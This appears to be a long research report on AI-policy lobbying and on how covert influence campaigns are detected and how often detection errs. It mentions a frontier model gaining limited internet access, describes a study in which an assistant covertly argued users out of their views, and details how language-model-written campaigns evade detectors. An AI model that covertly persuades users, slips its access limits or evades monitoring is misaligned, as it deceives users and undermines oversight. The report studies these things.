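Congressional hearings are a better place to look for distraction among politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted passages of testimony into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. If extinction had been the industry's main diversion, it should have been among those ideas.

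Leach found three shared ideas, none of which was extinction. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. Senators tended to drop the qualification. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

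Witnesses also presented AI as inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that some experts wanted a pause, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." His frightening forecast did not lead him to demand strict rules, because he also believed nobody could stop the technology.

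Leach calls the remaining idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building AI that carries American values and must stay ahead of China. The chief executive of a deepfake detection company warned the senators against copying China's "state-driven approach". The influencers Build American AI recruited in 2026 were therefore repeating an argument senators had already heard from company witnesses.

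Leach agrees with Kayser-Bril that the industry drew attention away from present harms such as automated scams and pollution, but in these hearings it did so mostly by promising benefits. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer has a reason to tolerate biased software in the meantime, whereas the fear that AI will escape human control is at least some reason to regulate it.

The study is only one researcher's reading of the transcripts. It illustrates themes without counting how often each came up, so it does not measure how much time the senators spent on extinction. Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants but elsewhere says that 21 people testified. The witness list also puts Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus under both academia and the technology industry, although both want much stricter rules than most companies do. Catastrophe did come up, as when Altman said his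 worst fear was that AI developers would "cause significant harm to the world".

Some testimony is relevant to whether companies wanted to burden their rivals. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, which critics saw as a way to keep competitors out. But he also asked in the same hearing that any new law not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. IBM's representative wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which would move much of the burden from the companies that build models to the businesses that use them.

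### Andrew Ng's charge

Kayser-Bril thinks that extinction talk protects AI companies from regulation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also believes that companies exploit fear, but he thinks they do it to bring regulation about. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) argues that large AI companies call the technology dangerous because regulation would block the free distribution of open models that compete with theirs. A company could have both motives if it wanted strict rules on open models and loose ones on everything else.

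California's SB 1047 was a good test of whether AI companies use fear against open models. Opponents of the bill, including Ng, said it would end the open release of powerful models, so a company that wanted that outcome should have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed the bill and released two open models of its own a year later. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

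Ng's charge fits other episodes better. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, was under state control, and suggested restrictions on Chinese models. DeepSeek had just embarrassed its American competitors with a cheap and capable product. OpenAI warned about China rather than extinction, but it was still using a risk argument against an open rival. Ng has an interest too. He heads AI Fund, which creates and invests in AI start-ups that benefit from cheap models and light rules.

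Companies that do not make AI can also gain by promoting fear of it. Blaming AI for layoffs can make an employer look modern rather than badly managed. Ng describes "AI washing", in which businesses that hired too many people during the pandemic blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

In his letter, Ng also accuses campaigners of surveying the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. As evidence, he cites a large study by an unnamed UK group, which he found through the newsletter AI Panic. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter, *AI PANIC*, lists an issue about a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* That study is almost certainly an experiment by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements.

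In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the researchers openly asked for $52,750 to study a "mobilization gap", in which polls showed that most people were worried about AI but few did anything about it. They proposed to show people harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and to measure whether each made them more willing to sign a petition or join a group, which campaigners could use immediately.

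*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about different harms, then combined measures of willingness to act into an index.

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
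| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act against harms that were already happening and harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

The post compares these results with behaviour outside the laboratory. PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the gap in concern may be smaller than the gap between those numbers.

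Ng also wrote that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act, which matches the results of a different test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction came last in every demographic group. The two studies agree about extinction but not about jobs, which suggests that the rest of the ranking depends on the wording, the sample or what counts as action.

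Ng is right that some campaigners choose their messages this way. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of the Seismic Foundation and a campaign agency, want policies to reduce the risk of human extinction. Because talk of extinction does not mobilise people, they recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. A parent could join a campaign about chatbots and children without learning that its organisers were most worried about extinction.

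Testing messages is not an influence operation if the organisers sign their work and say only what they believe. They can care about children as well as extinction, and companies test messages too. But the arguments a reader hears most often may be the ones that tested best. Ng proposes checking whether a group's position is consistent or changes with the audience. That is sensible if the check also applies to groups such as Build American AI, which adapted its case for American AI to mothers and then to political commentators.

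Campaigners for AI regulation, including companies, may not need to make the public fear catastrophe to win its support. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that a first round of research failed to make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophic risks. Yet participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

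### Oil companies and nuclear power

In a letter, Ng compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear energy. Ng says that oil companies worked for years to create the fear of nuclear energy, and that as a result countries built fewer reactors and millions of people died early from air pollution. The letter gives no source for these claims.

The part about deaths is plausible. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. If that estimate is right, building more reactors would have prevented more deaths.

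The evidence that oil companies created the fear is much weaker. The best-known link is a donation of about $200,000 that Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, reportedly made in 1969 to help start the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Its founder, David Brower, had fallen out with the Sierra Club partly over a nuclear plant in California, and the new group became a prominent opponent of nuclear power. But the donation does not show that Anderson meant to fund opposition to nuclear power, and he gave to other environmental causes too. In the late 2010s the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade body, lobbied against subsidies for nuclear plants, but it objected on grounds of cost.

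Oil companies also had reasons to want nuclear power to succeed. Gulf Oil bought the reactor company General Atomic in 1967, and Exxon set up a business that made nuclear fuel. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Some fossil fuel money did go to opponents of nuclear power, but nobody has produced documents, comparable to the Plaza Hotel memos, that show the industry planned to frighten the public.

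### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

By the second half of 2026, AI companies' leaders were asking for much more than making AI risk a global priority. In July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading laboratories since 2023. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to keep AI under human control, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, an admission that seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

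Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would make the most advanced laboratories assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The law would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

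David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had earlier blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for hostility to AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks has a side in this dispute, but the charge deserves an answer. Anthropic is large enough to afford evaluators and assessments, but a new competitor might not be. Anthropic also gives money to a group that campaigns for AI safety rules.

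However, the plan targets the most advanced laboratories, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would hurt the leader most, since it has the most to gain from using its newest model. To show regulatory capture, a critic would need to find a provision that, like the scrubber rule, burdens rivals without making anyone safer, such as a low size threshold. No such law exists yet, so Sacks has at most identified an attempt at capture.

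In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported nearly the opposite complaint from safety advocates, who thought the bill weaker than the main one Congress already had. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

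A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to write a bill with so few requirements. The draft is consistent with wanting one mild national law to replace several stricter state laws. It is also consistent with a sincere company asking only for what it thought Congress would pass. Amodei's public plan, published a few weeks after the leak, sounded tougher than the private draft. The difference might reflect the backlash, a change of mind, or a habit of asking for more in public than in private. Later drafts should help show which.

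OpenAI's position is less consistent. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Brockman is also one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which spends money to oppose AI rules. They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Both companies may be arguing in good faith, but the choice of measure would help determine which of them reached a limit first.

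A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its proposals are. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted less than two weeks, and a cautious company with no views on extinction might have done the same after such a lapse. All the companies went on building more powerful systems. Their leaders say that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That may be true, but a company that did not want to stop would also say it.

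Sincere belief is the explanation in the table whose expectations best match the evidence. Several leaders described the danger before they had anything to sell, and some of their staff say things that embarrass their employers. Extinction talk did not reduce concern about other harms in the one large test of that expectation. Companies have sometimes tried to burden rivals, but OpenAI opposed the bill that would have offered the best chance to do so. Nobody seems to have tested the advertising theory by comparing the dates of warnings and product launches. The most likely explanation is that belief produced many of the warnings, while commercial interest influenced which remedies the companies supported.

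### Why an interest does not make an argument false

Even if every executive who warned of extinction had done so to make money, AI could still escape human control. That risk depends on what the systems can do and how well people can restrain them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who both testified to the Senate and signed the pause letter, also argue that the risk is real, and neither runs an AI company. Readers who distrust the companies can examine the two academics' arguments instead.

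If a company would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, its warning gives readers no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 2% because the company might profit would make sense only if companies issued such warnings more often when the danger was not real.

The same holds for people who profit from reassurance. Readers cannot conclude from Ng's investments that open models are dangerous, or from Sacks's politics that Amodei's plan is a good one.

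## How covert campaigns are detected, and how often detection errs

A company can profit from an argument without paying anyone to make it, so investigators look for evidence of payments, instructions or the means used to spread the message. The sponsor's own files are the best source. Software that looks for similar posts provides much weaker evidence, because it can usually show only that somebody organised the posts, and it sometimes flags posts that nobody organised.

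### Internal documents

Lawsuits, official inquiries, whistleblowers and hackers have exposed internal documents. A contract or a brief can show who paid, what they asked for and what they knew, and no other detection method can establish all three.

Documents also let researchers check their other methods. South Korea's secret service used Twitter accounts to influence the 2012 presidential election, and court records later listed those accounts, whose names came from agents' own laptops. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) studied the campaign in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* because these records were available. Without "ground truth", such as the verified identities of the agents and the people instructing them, researchers can hardly judge how large or effective a campaign was.

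Documents arrive late and cover only the organisations that somebody sued or hacked, and whoever releases them can choose which pages the public sees. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes how a US State Department official leaked screenshots as proof that a government office had practised "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. According to DiResta, the full files show that the office sent researchers 15 relevant tips, that the researchers thought nine worth mentioning to a platform, and that none of the tips included a request to censor anything. DiResta helped run the research project and has a reputation to defend, but links to the full documents so readers can check this account.

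### Election, lobbying and tax filings

Filings are most useful for tracing money when every organisation in the chain must name its donors. Koltai used them to trace $125 million into Leading the Future's network and $40 million out of the super PAC, split equally between Think Big and American Mission. Investigators have to avoid counting that $40 million twice, because it appears both as the super PAC's spending and as the other two committees' income.

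On the other side of the AI dispute, three super PACs reported receiving a total of $24.3 million from Public First Action, a dark-money group, but their filings don't show who funded the group. The public knows that Anthropic gave it $40 million only because the company announced the donation.

Lobbying reports name clients and the bills that interest them, but need not itemise what a client spends on persuading the public. For example, the drug makers' trade association PhRMA spent a record $38.19 million on lobbying in 2025. Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, ten days before President Trump signed a law on them that PhRMA wanted. The lobbying total does not show whether anyone paid for the article. Non-profits list many of their grants in their tax returns, but the returns may not appear until most of a year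 after the period they cover, when a legislature may already have voted.

### Advertising archives

Some platforms keep a public archive of political advertisements, which anyone can search by advertiser. Koltai used Google's archive to compare the messages that different voters saw. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" while American Mission was promoting its candidate in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both groups. Super PACs that Public First Action funds also adjusted their advertisements to suit supporters or critics of Trump.

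None of these advertisements mentions AI, so a search of the archive for "artificial intelligence" would have missed them all. Koltai first had to get the committees' names from election filings. An archive also covers only ads bought from the platform. When an agency pays an influencer directly, the result is an ordinary post, which the archive does not include.

### Following links to Urban Legend

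A tracked link lets an agency see which creator sent each visitor. In the campaigns that Dowdell studied, creators usually posted a shortened address from the service Bitly. Anyone who clicked on it passed almost instantly through a second address, mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign, and then arrived at the article. Tracking clicks is routine, but Model Republic notes that it was unusual for an intermediary to do it instead of the destination website.

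Dowdell collected posts whose links passed through that second address, then had to show whose address it was. WIRED had reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used the domain exc.to, and one creator who confirmed a contract with the firm had posted links from it. Those links were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the newer links also led to web addresses with a tag giving the visitor's source as "urban_legend", and none had a tag for another source without also having one for Urban Legend.

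Anyone can type a tag at the end of a web address, and two firms might use the same tracking service, so either piece of evidence would be weaker alone. Together they are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the links. They are weaker evidence that it paid for any particular post, because an unpaid follower can copy a creator's link and share it with the code still attached. The links are even weaker evidence of who the client was.

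The method also misses posts when a creator pastes an article's plain address, which contains no code, or when an agency reads about the investigation and changes its domain.

Publication records can add to the evidence from links. Lyceum, a website that launched in June 2026, published policy editorials without bylines, and every editorial from its first two months was the subject of an Urban Legend campaign. This pattern suggests that the site had an arrangement with the agency or its clients, but it does not show who approached whom.

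Operators who expect to be investigated can use many disposable web addresses. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) traced 16 such addresses to a single redirect server, which sent readers to three imitations of real news sites. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, attributed the network with "high confidence" to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. The shared server exposed the network, since replacing a link is much easier than rebuilding everything behind it. Researchers can identify commercial operators in a similar way. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) used an Israeli firm's digital infrastructure to find a campaign in which the firm trained government employees in Angola.

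### Reading Acutus's code

Every visitor to The Wire by Acutus downloaded the program that ran the site, and the program included parts of the editors' private interface. Johnston found a field for background information for the AI to use when "writing the story", and a message for editors that began "No interviews uploaded via the reporter API yet". The operators had built these features, but the code doesn't show whether anyone used them, since programmers often leave unused features in place.

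The site's story database was better evidence of use. Anyone who opened the web address that supplied articles to the homepage could also see a record of how each article was produced. In some records, a field called "aiOriginalText" held the model's wording beside a suggested correction. The timestamps showed that someone typically clicked "publish" 10 seconds after dealing with the last problem the automated reviewer had raised.

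Neither source named a payer. One article's source log listed "PhRMA statements," although the article quoted nobody from PhRMA. A client might have supplied the material, or the software might have copied a public press release, as it seems to have done with many of its quotations. Johnston therefore had to infer the funder from other evidence.

Johnston had earlier found that Leading the Future's websites shared legal and technical features with those of other Targeted Victory clients. This is decent evidence that the same people built the sites, but web designers reuse their work, so two clients with the same page template may have no other connection.

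Old copies of a website's code can reveal a false measure of public support. The US government's comment website, regulations.gov, used to ask people who attached a file how many people or organisations their comment represented. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad compared copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive and found that the question was removed on 4 September 2026. Before then, anyone could have exaggerated support for a position without inventing commenters.

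### Matching text

The simplest software for finding organised comments removes capitals and punctuation and looks for identical text. A looser version looks for comments that share most of their words. Tran and colleagues used both methods to remove mass campaigns from their collection of comments on AI policy. In many such campaigns, a group writes a letter and real supporters send it, so a match does not show that the senders are fake.

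Among the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, Model Republic counted seven accounts that claimed the bill "strips Trump" of power, four that invoked his authority as "Commander in Chief", and two that used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners" (relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026). People on the same side of a dispute often pick up the same phrases, so most of these matches are weak evidence of coordination.

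Two posts also had a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The letters look alike on many screens, so a person copying the text would probably not notice the mistake, and two people are unlikely to make it independently. The posts almost certainly had a common source. That source could have been a paid brief, a memo that a campaigner sent round without offering payment, or the first of the two posts. The bill's sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, accused the influencers of taking money, but there was no direct evidence that they had.

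### Networks of coordinated accounts

Researchers can look for groups of accounts that act together too often, instead of judging each account separately. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested a simple rule on campaigns that Twitter had exposed. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if both retweeted the same message within a minute on at least ten occasions. They counted an account as detected if it had at least one link.

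Researchers expected copied posts to help identify covert campaigns because hired posters have little reason to make an effort. A worker with several accounts and a daily quota will copy and paste. Campaign accounts also posted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users were more active in the evening.

The rule detected 74% of the accounts in an average campaign. For Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, it detected more than 80% while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary users. The team made the test harder by comparing the campaign's accounts with users from the same country who were about as active and, in some comparisons, used the same hashtags. People who joined a genuine German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination coordinated no more than a random sample of users.

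These figures may overstate the method's accuracy. Twitter does not reveal how it finds campaigns, and if it used a similar rule, the researchers were partly testing the rule against itself. They added the South Korean case because its account names came from laptops, not from Twitter. But the test still cannot include undiscovered campaigns, which are probably better at hiding.

The number of innocent accounts a rule flags depends on the comparison group. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found that ordinary political communities also showed some of the patterns of covert campaigns. They concluded that coordination is a matter of degree, and that classifying accounts with a yes-or-no answer can overstate the number that belong to campaigns. Schoch and colleagues object that the earlier study used members of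 Congress and the British Parliament, whose staff often run their accounts, to represent ordinary citizens. That criticism is fair if the goal is to tell whether apparent citizens are real. But professional advocacy groups on both sides of the AI debate also have staff who post the same announcement at the same time, so the 1% error rate is probably too low for them.

### Campaigns written by language models

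A language model can word a message differently for every account, which removes the copying that older detection methods look for. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this weakens those methods by planting invented campaigns among real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which posted ten ordinary items a day as cover, along with either one or four that pushed the campaign's story.

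The table gives each detector's score before and after the campaign made a simple change. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every campaign channel as more suspicious than every real one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Score when the campaign is careless | Score after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1, if channels copy one text | 0.36 to 0.53, if each channel rewords it |
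| Posting at the same time | 0.95 to 0.97, if channels post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54, if they spread posts over six hours |
| The same link | 1, if posts carry the link | No useful signal, if they leave it out |
| Similar meaning | 1, at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94, at one vaguely worded post a day |

The first three changes take an operator almost no effort. Software that compares meaning did much better, and matched posts in Russian with posts in English. Its scores for the quiet campaigns are misleadingly good, because an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one campaign channel.

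To catch 80% of the channels in the harder of the two quiet campaigns, the detector had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels. It flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A cruder detector, which compared words, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. Channels were most at risk of being flagged if they relayed the same news agencies or echoed one another, which innocent channels routinely do. Some of the groups were very small, so the exact percentages matter less than the uneven spread of errors.

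The campaigns were synthetic, and their channels were only two weeks old. Real operators can spend months giving an account a believable history, which would probably make their campaigns harder to detect.

### Machine-text detectors

Programs such as Pangram and GPTZero estimate whether a language model wrote a text. In a small test for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both correctly identified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with either program wrongly flagging up to about 1.5% of human texts as AI-written.

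That is still accurate enough to judge Acutus. Pangram labelled about 65 of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written. If people had written all 94, we would expect only one or two false alarms at a 1.5% error rate. Pangram labelled most of the rest "partly AI", which is a less reliable label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both programs on student essays from before ChatGPT existed, so nearly any sign of AI was a mistake. False alarms were very rare for the plain "AI" label and much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" results.

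A "human" result is weaker evidence than an "AI" result because many detectors miss rewritten text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two other detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. They caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most of Pangram's high scores disappeared after software reworked the text to sound human.

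Even when a detector correctly identifies whether a text was written with AI, the result does not show whether anyone sponsored it. A retired teacher may use a chatbot to tidy up a sincere letter to a regulator, and a lobbyist may write a deceptive one by hand.

### When most flags are wrong

A detector with a low error rate can still produce a great many false accusations if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 comments on an AI rule, of which 200 belong to a covert campaign. A detector catches 90% of campaign comments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It correctly flags 180 comments and misses 20. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest ones. That makes 278 flags, of which about 65% are right:

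180 / (180 + 98) ≈ 0.65

The detector's quality is the same in every row of the next table. Only the number of campaign comments changes.

| Campaign comments among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |

A regulator who threw out every flagged comment would therefore exclude 98 honest people in the middle case and, in the last case, more honest people than campaigners.

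A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the regulator applied another test with the same error rates to the 278 flagged comments, and the two tests erred independently, about 162 campaign comments and one honest one would remain. But two programs that compare wording will both flag church members who all used the same template letter. Telephoning a sample of the senders would be a much better second check. In a case like the broadband industry's fake comments, it would quickly turn up people who had never submitted a comment.

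The same arithmetic applies to headline estimates. *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported an estimate by the company Cyabra that inauthentic accounts produced 18.7% of the posts on X about five election races. If that figure is simply the share of posts that a detector flagged, and the detector catches 90% of inauthentic posts, the true share depends on how often it wrongly flags genuine ones. The true share is about 20% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts and about 11% if it wrongly flags 10%, so readers need the false alarm rate to interpret the estimate.

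### Coordination, payment and sincerity

Finding a network does not reveal who hired it. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from November 2026, identified more than 400 accounts that sided with Nvidia and its chief executive in disputes over selling chips to China. They posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. About 80% listed the United States as their location, but X warned that nearly all of those locations might be inaccurate. Six accounts made the same point about Nvidia's chips in almost identical words.

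The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is strong, and Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The client is still unknown. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Their posts would also have suited an investor in Nvidia or a company that resells its chips. The network also promoted a side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that it works for several clients and was paid to post about chips.

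Platforms can see data that outsiders can't, such as internet addresses, login patterns and the devices people use. This data can show that one office ran 50 accounts. DiResta explains that it may make a platform confident that a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it.

Proof that someone was paid doesn't show whether they believed the message. The best evidence of that is what they said before they were paid. If a creator had argued for chip exports for two years before signing a contract to do so, the payment probably bought more posts, and perhaps a different emphasis, but not the opinion. Payment is a more likely explanation for the opinion if the creator had never mentioned chips or had argued against exporting them.

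Investigators face a similar problem when they try to infer influence from results. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule may match what one group wanted even if that group did not capture the regulator. An official may have had independent reasons to choose the same rule.

### Looking for covert amplification of an opponent's claims

Sponsors who secretly promote their opponents' weakest claims are especially hard to catch. Investigators usually ask whom a message benefits and look for that party's money, but a post saying that every email uses a bottle of water appears to benefit critics of AI. Thousands of sincere posts also make the same claim in the same words.

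The sponsor may not need to write anything, because it can pay to promote a real campaigner's worst post or have accounts share it. Alethea describes more than 1,000 accounts that quoted other posts without adding text, which kept them out of keyword searches.

A successful campaign also makes itself harder to detect, because the people it persuades start to resemble its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw signs of this in a simulated version of Telegram. In each of two trials, 15 ordinary channels began repeating a campaign's claims, and the detector flagged 11 of them as suspicious. However, it also flagged more than half of all ordinary channels in the simulation, so the extra risk to the persuaded ones is uncertain. In a real dispute, such a mistake would mean accusing residents near a data centre of working for the company they oppose.

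Investigators would therefore do better to start with a contractor already known to work for the industry than to search for the claim. They could then list everything promoted through the contractor's tracking links, advertising accounts and servers. Dowdell's collection, which is a start on such a list, includes three articles that favour caution about AI. Urban Legend works for all sorts of clients, so the most likely explanation is that one of them wanted caution. If the articles were unusually poor and an opponent of regulation had paid for them, that would suggest a different motive.

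Researchers could then compare the contractor's claims with those of genuine critics. People who did not know where each post came from would grade its claim as strong or weak. Suppose 15% of genuine critics' posts about data centres used the bottle figure, but 60% of the contractor's did. That would be suspicious, though an agency paid by the click would also favour alarming claims. Researchers could allow for this by checking whether the contractor ignored strong claims that were equally alarming and popular.

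Researchers can also look at what happens when a platform removes a network or a contract ends, because posts that depended on it should decline. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* used this reasoning to examine viral claims that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced accounts supporting right-wing movements in Germany, Britain and the United States. It found no notable decline. To test the water claim this way, researchers would choose the accounts and the measure in advance, and check that posts about other complaints had not fallen at the same time. If only posts repeating the bottle figure fell, that would show that the network had been spreading the figure, but not why.

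To learn the motive, investigators would need a brief, an invoice, or login records showing that the same people ran accounts attacking the industry and accounts defending it. Platforms hold the login records. Twitter used to give outside researchers data on the networks it removed, but DiResta says such cooperation has largely ended. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy, and X released few details about what those 200 had done. X and OpenAI both have a stake in the dispute over data centres, so their claims about who is behind the opposition need independent checking.

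## Whether the campaigns changed what people and politicians attend to

Proving who paid for a campaign does not show that it had any effect. For example, The Wire by Acutus fooled some of the people it interviewed but had almost no readers.

A sponsor may want to draw public attention toward or away from a risk, change people's opinion of a policy, or get politicians to act differently. Politicians can do so even if the public's attention and opinions stay the same. A campaign can also succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. For example, advertisements against a candidate who supports AI safety rules could defeat the candidate but make thousands of voters think about AI safety for the first time.

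### What a convincing test needs

To show that a campaign worked, researchers need to know when the change happened, whether it also happened among similar people the campaign did not reach, and how much of the intended audience saw the message.

Suppose 4% of voters in a group of districts name AI as the country's most important problem in January. A super PAC runs advertisements about AI there for six months, and by July the figure is 9%. In similar districts without the advertisements, the figure rises from 4% to 8%. The campaign can account for about one point of the five-point rise, and news and events probably account for the rest. Even that one point is doubtful if the super PAC picked districts where interest in AI was already growing. King and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of news outlets by choosing the publication dates at random.

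Detecting small effects also requires very large surveys. Researchers would need to question about 12,000 people in each group of districts to have an 80% chance of telling 9% from 8% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A normal poll of 1,000 people would probably miss the difference.

| Outcome | What to measure before and after | Whom to compare | How to measure exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
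| Public attention | Answers to an open question about the most important problem | Similar people or places that the campaign did not reach | Advertisements shown and posts viewed |
| Public opinion | Support for a particular policy | People whom researchers randomly assigned to see something else | Whether each person saw the message, and how often |
| Politicians' behaviour | Votes, bills they sponsor, public positions | Legislators with similar records who had less to fear from the sponsor | Money spent for or against them, and threats they knew about |

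### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an unusually realistic test of covert persuasion. The researchers built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

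The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. AI executives have also taken an interest in the idea, and Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it, so an AI company might plausibly want to promote it.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction, so the true effect could be zero.

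One reason for the weak result is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested questions about money and work. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen the chatbot mention basic income.

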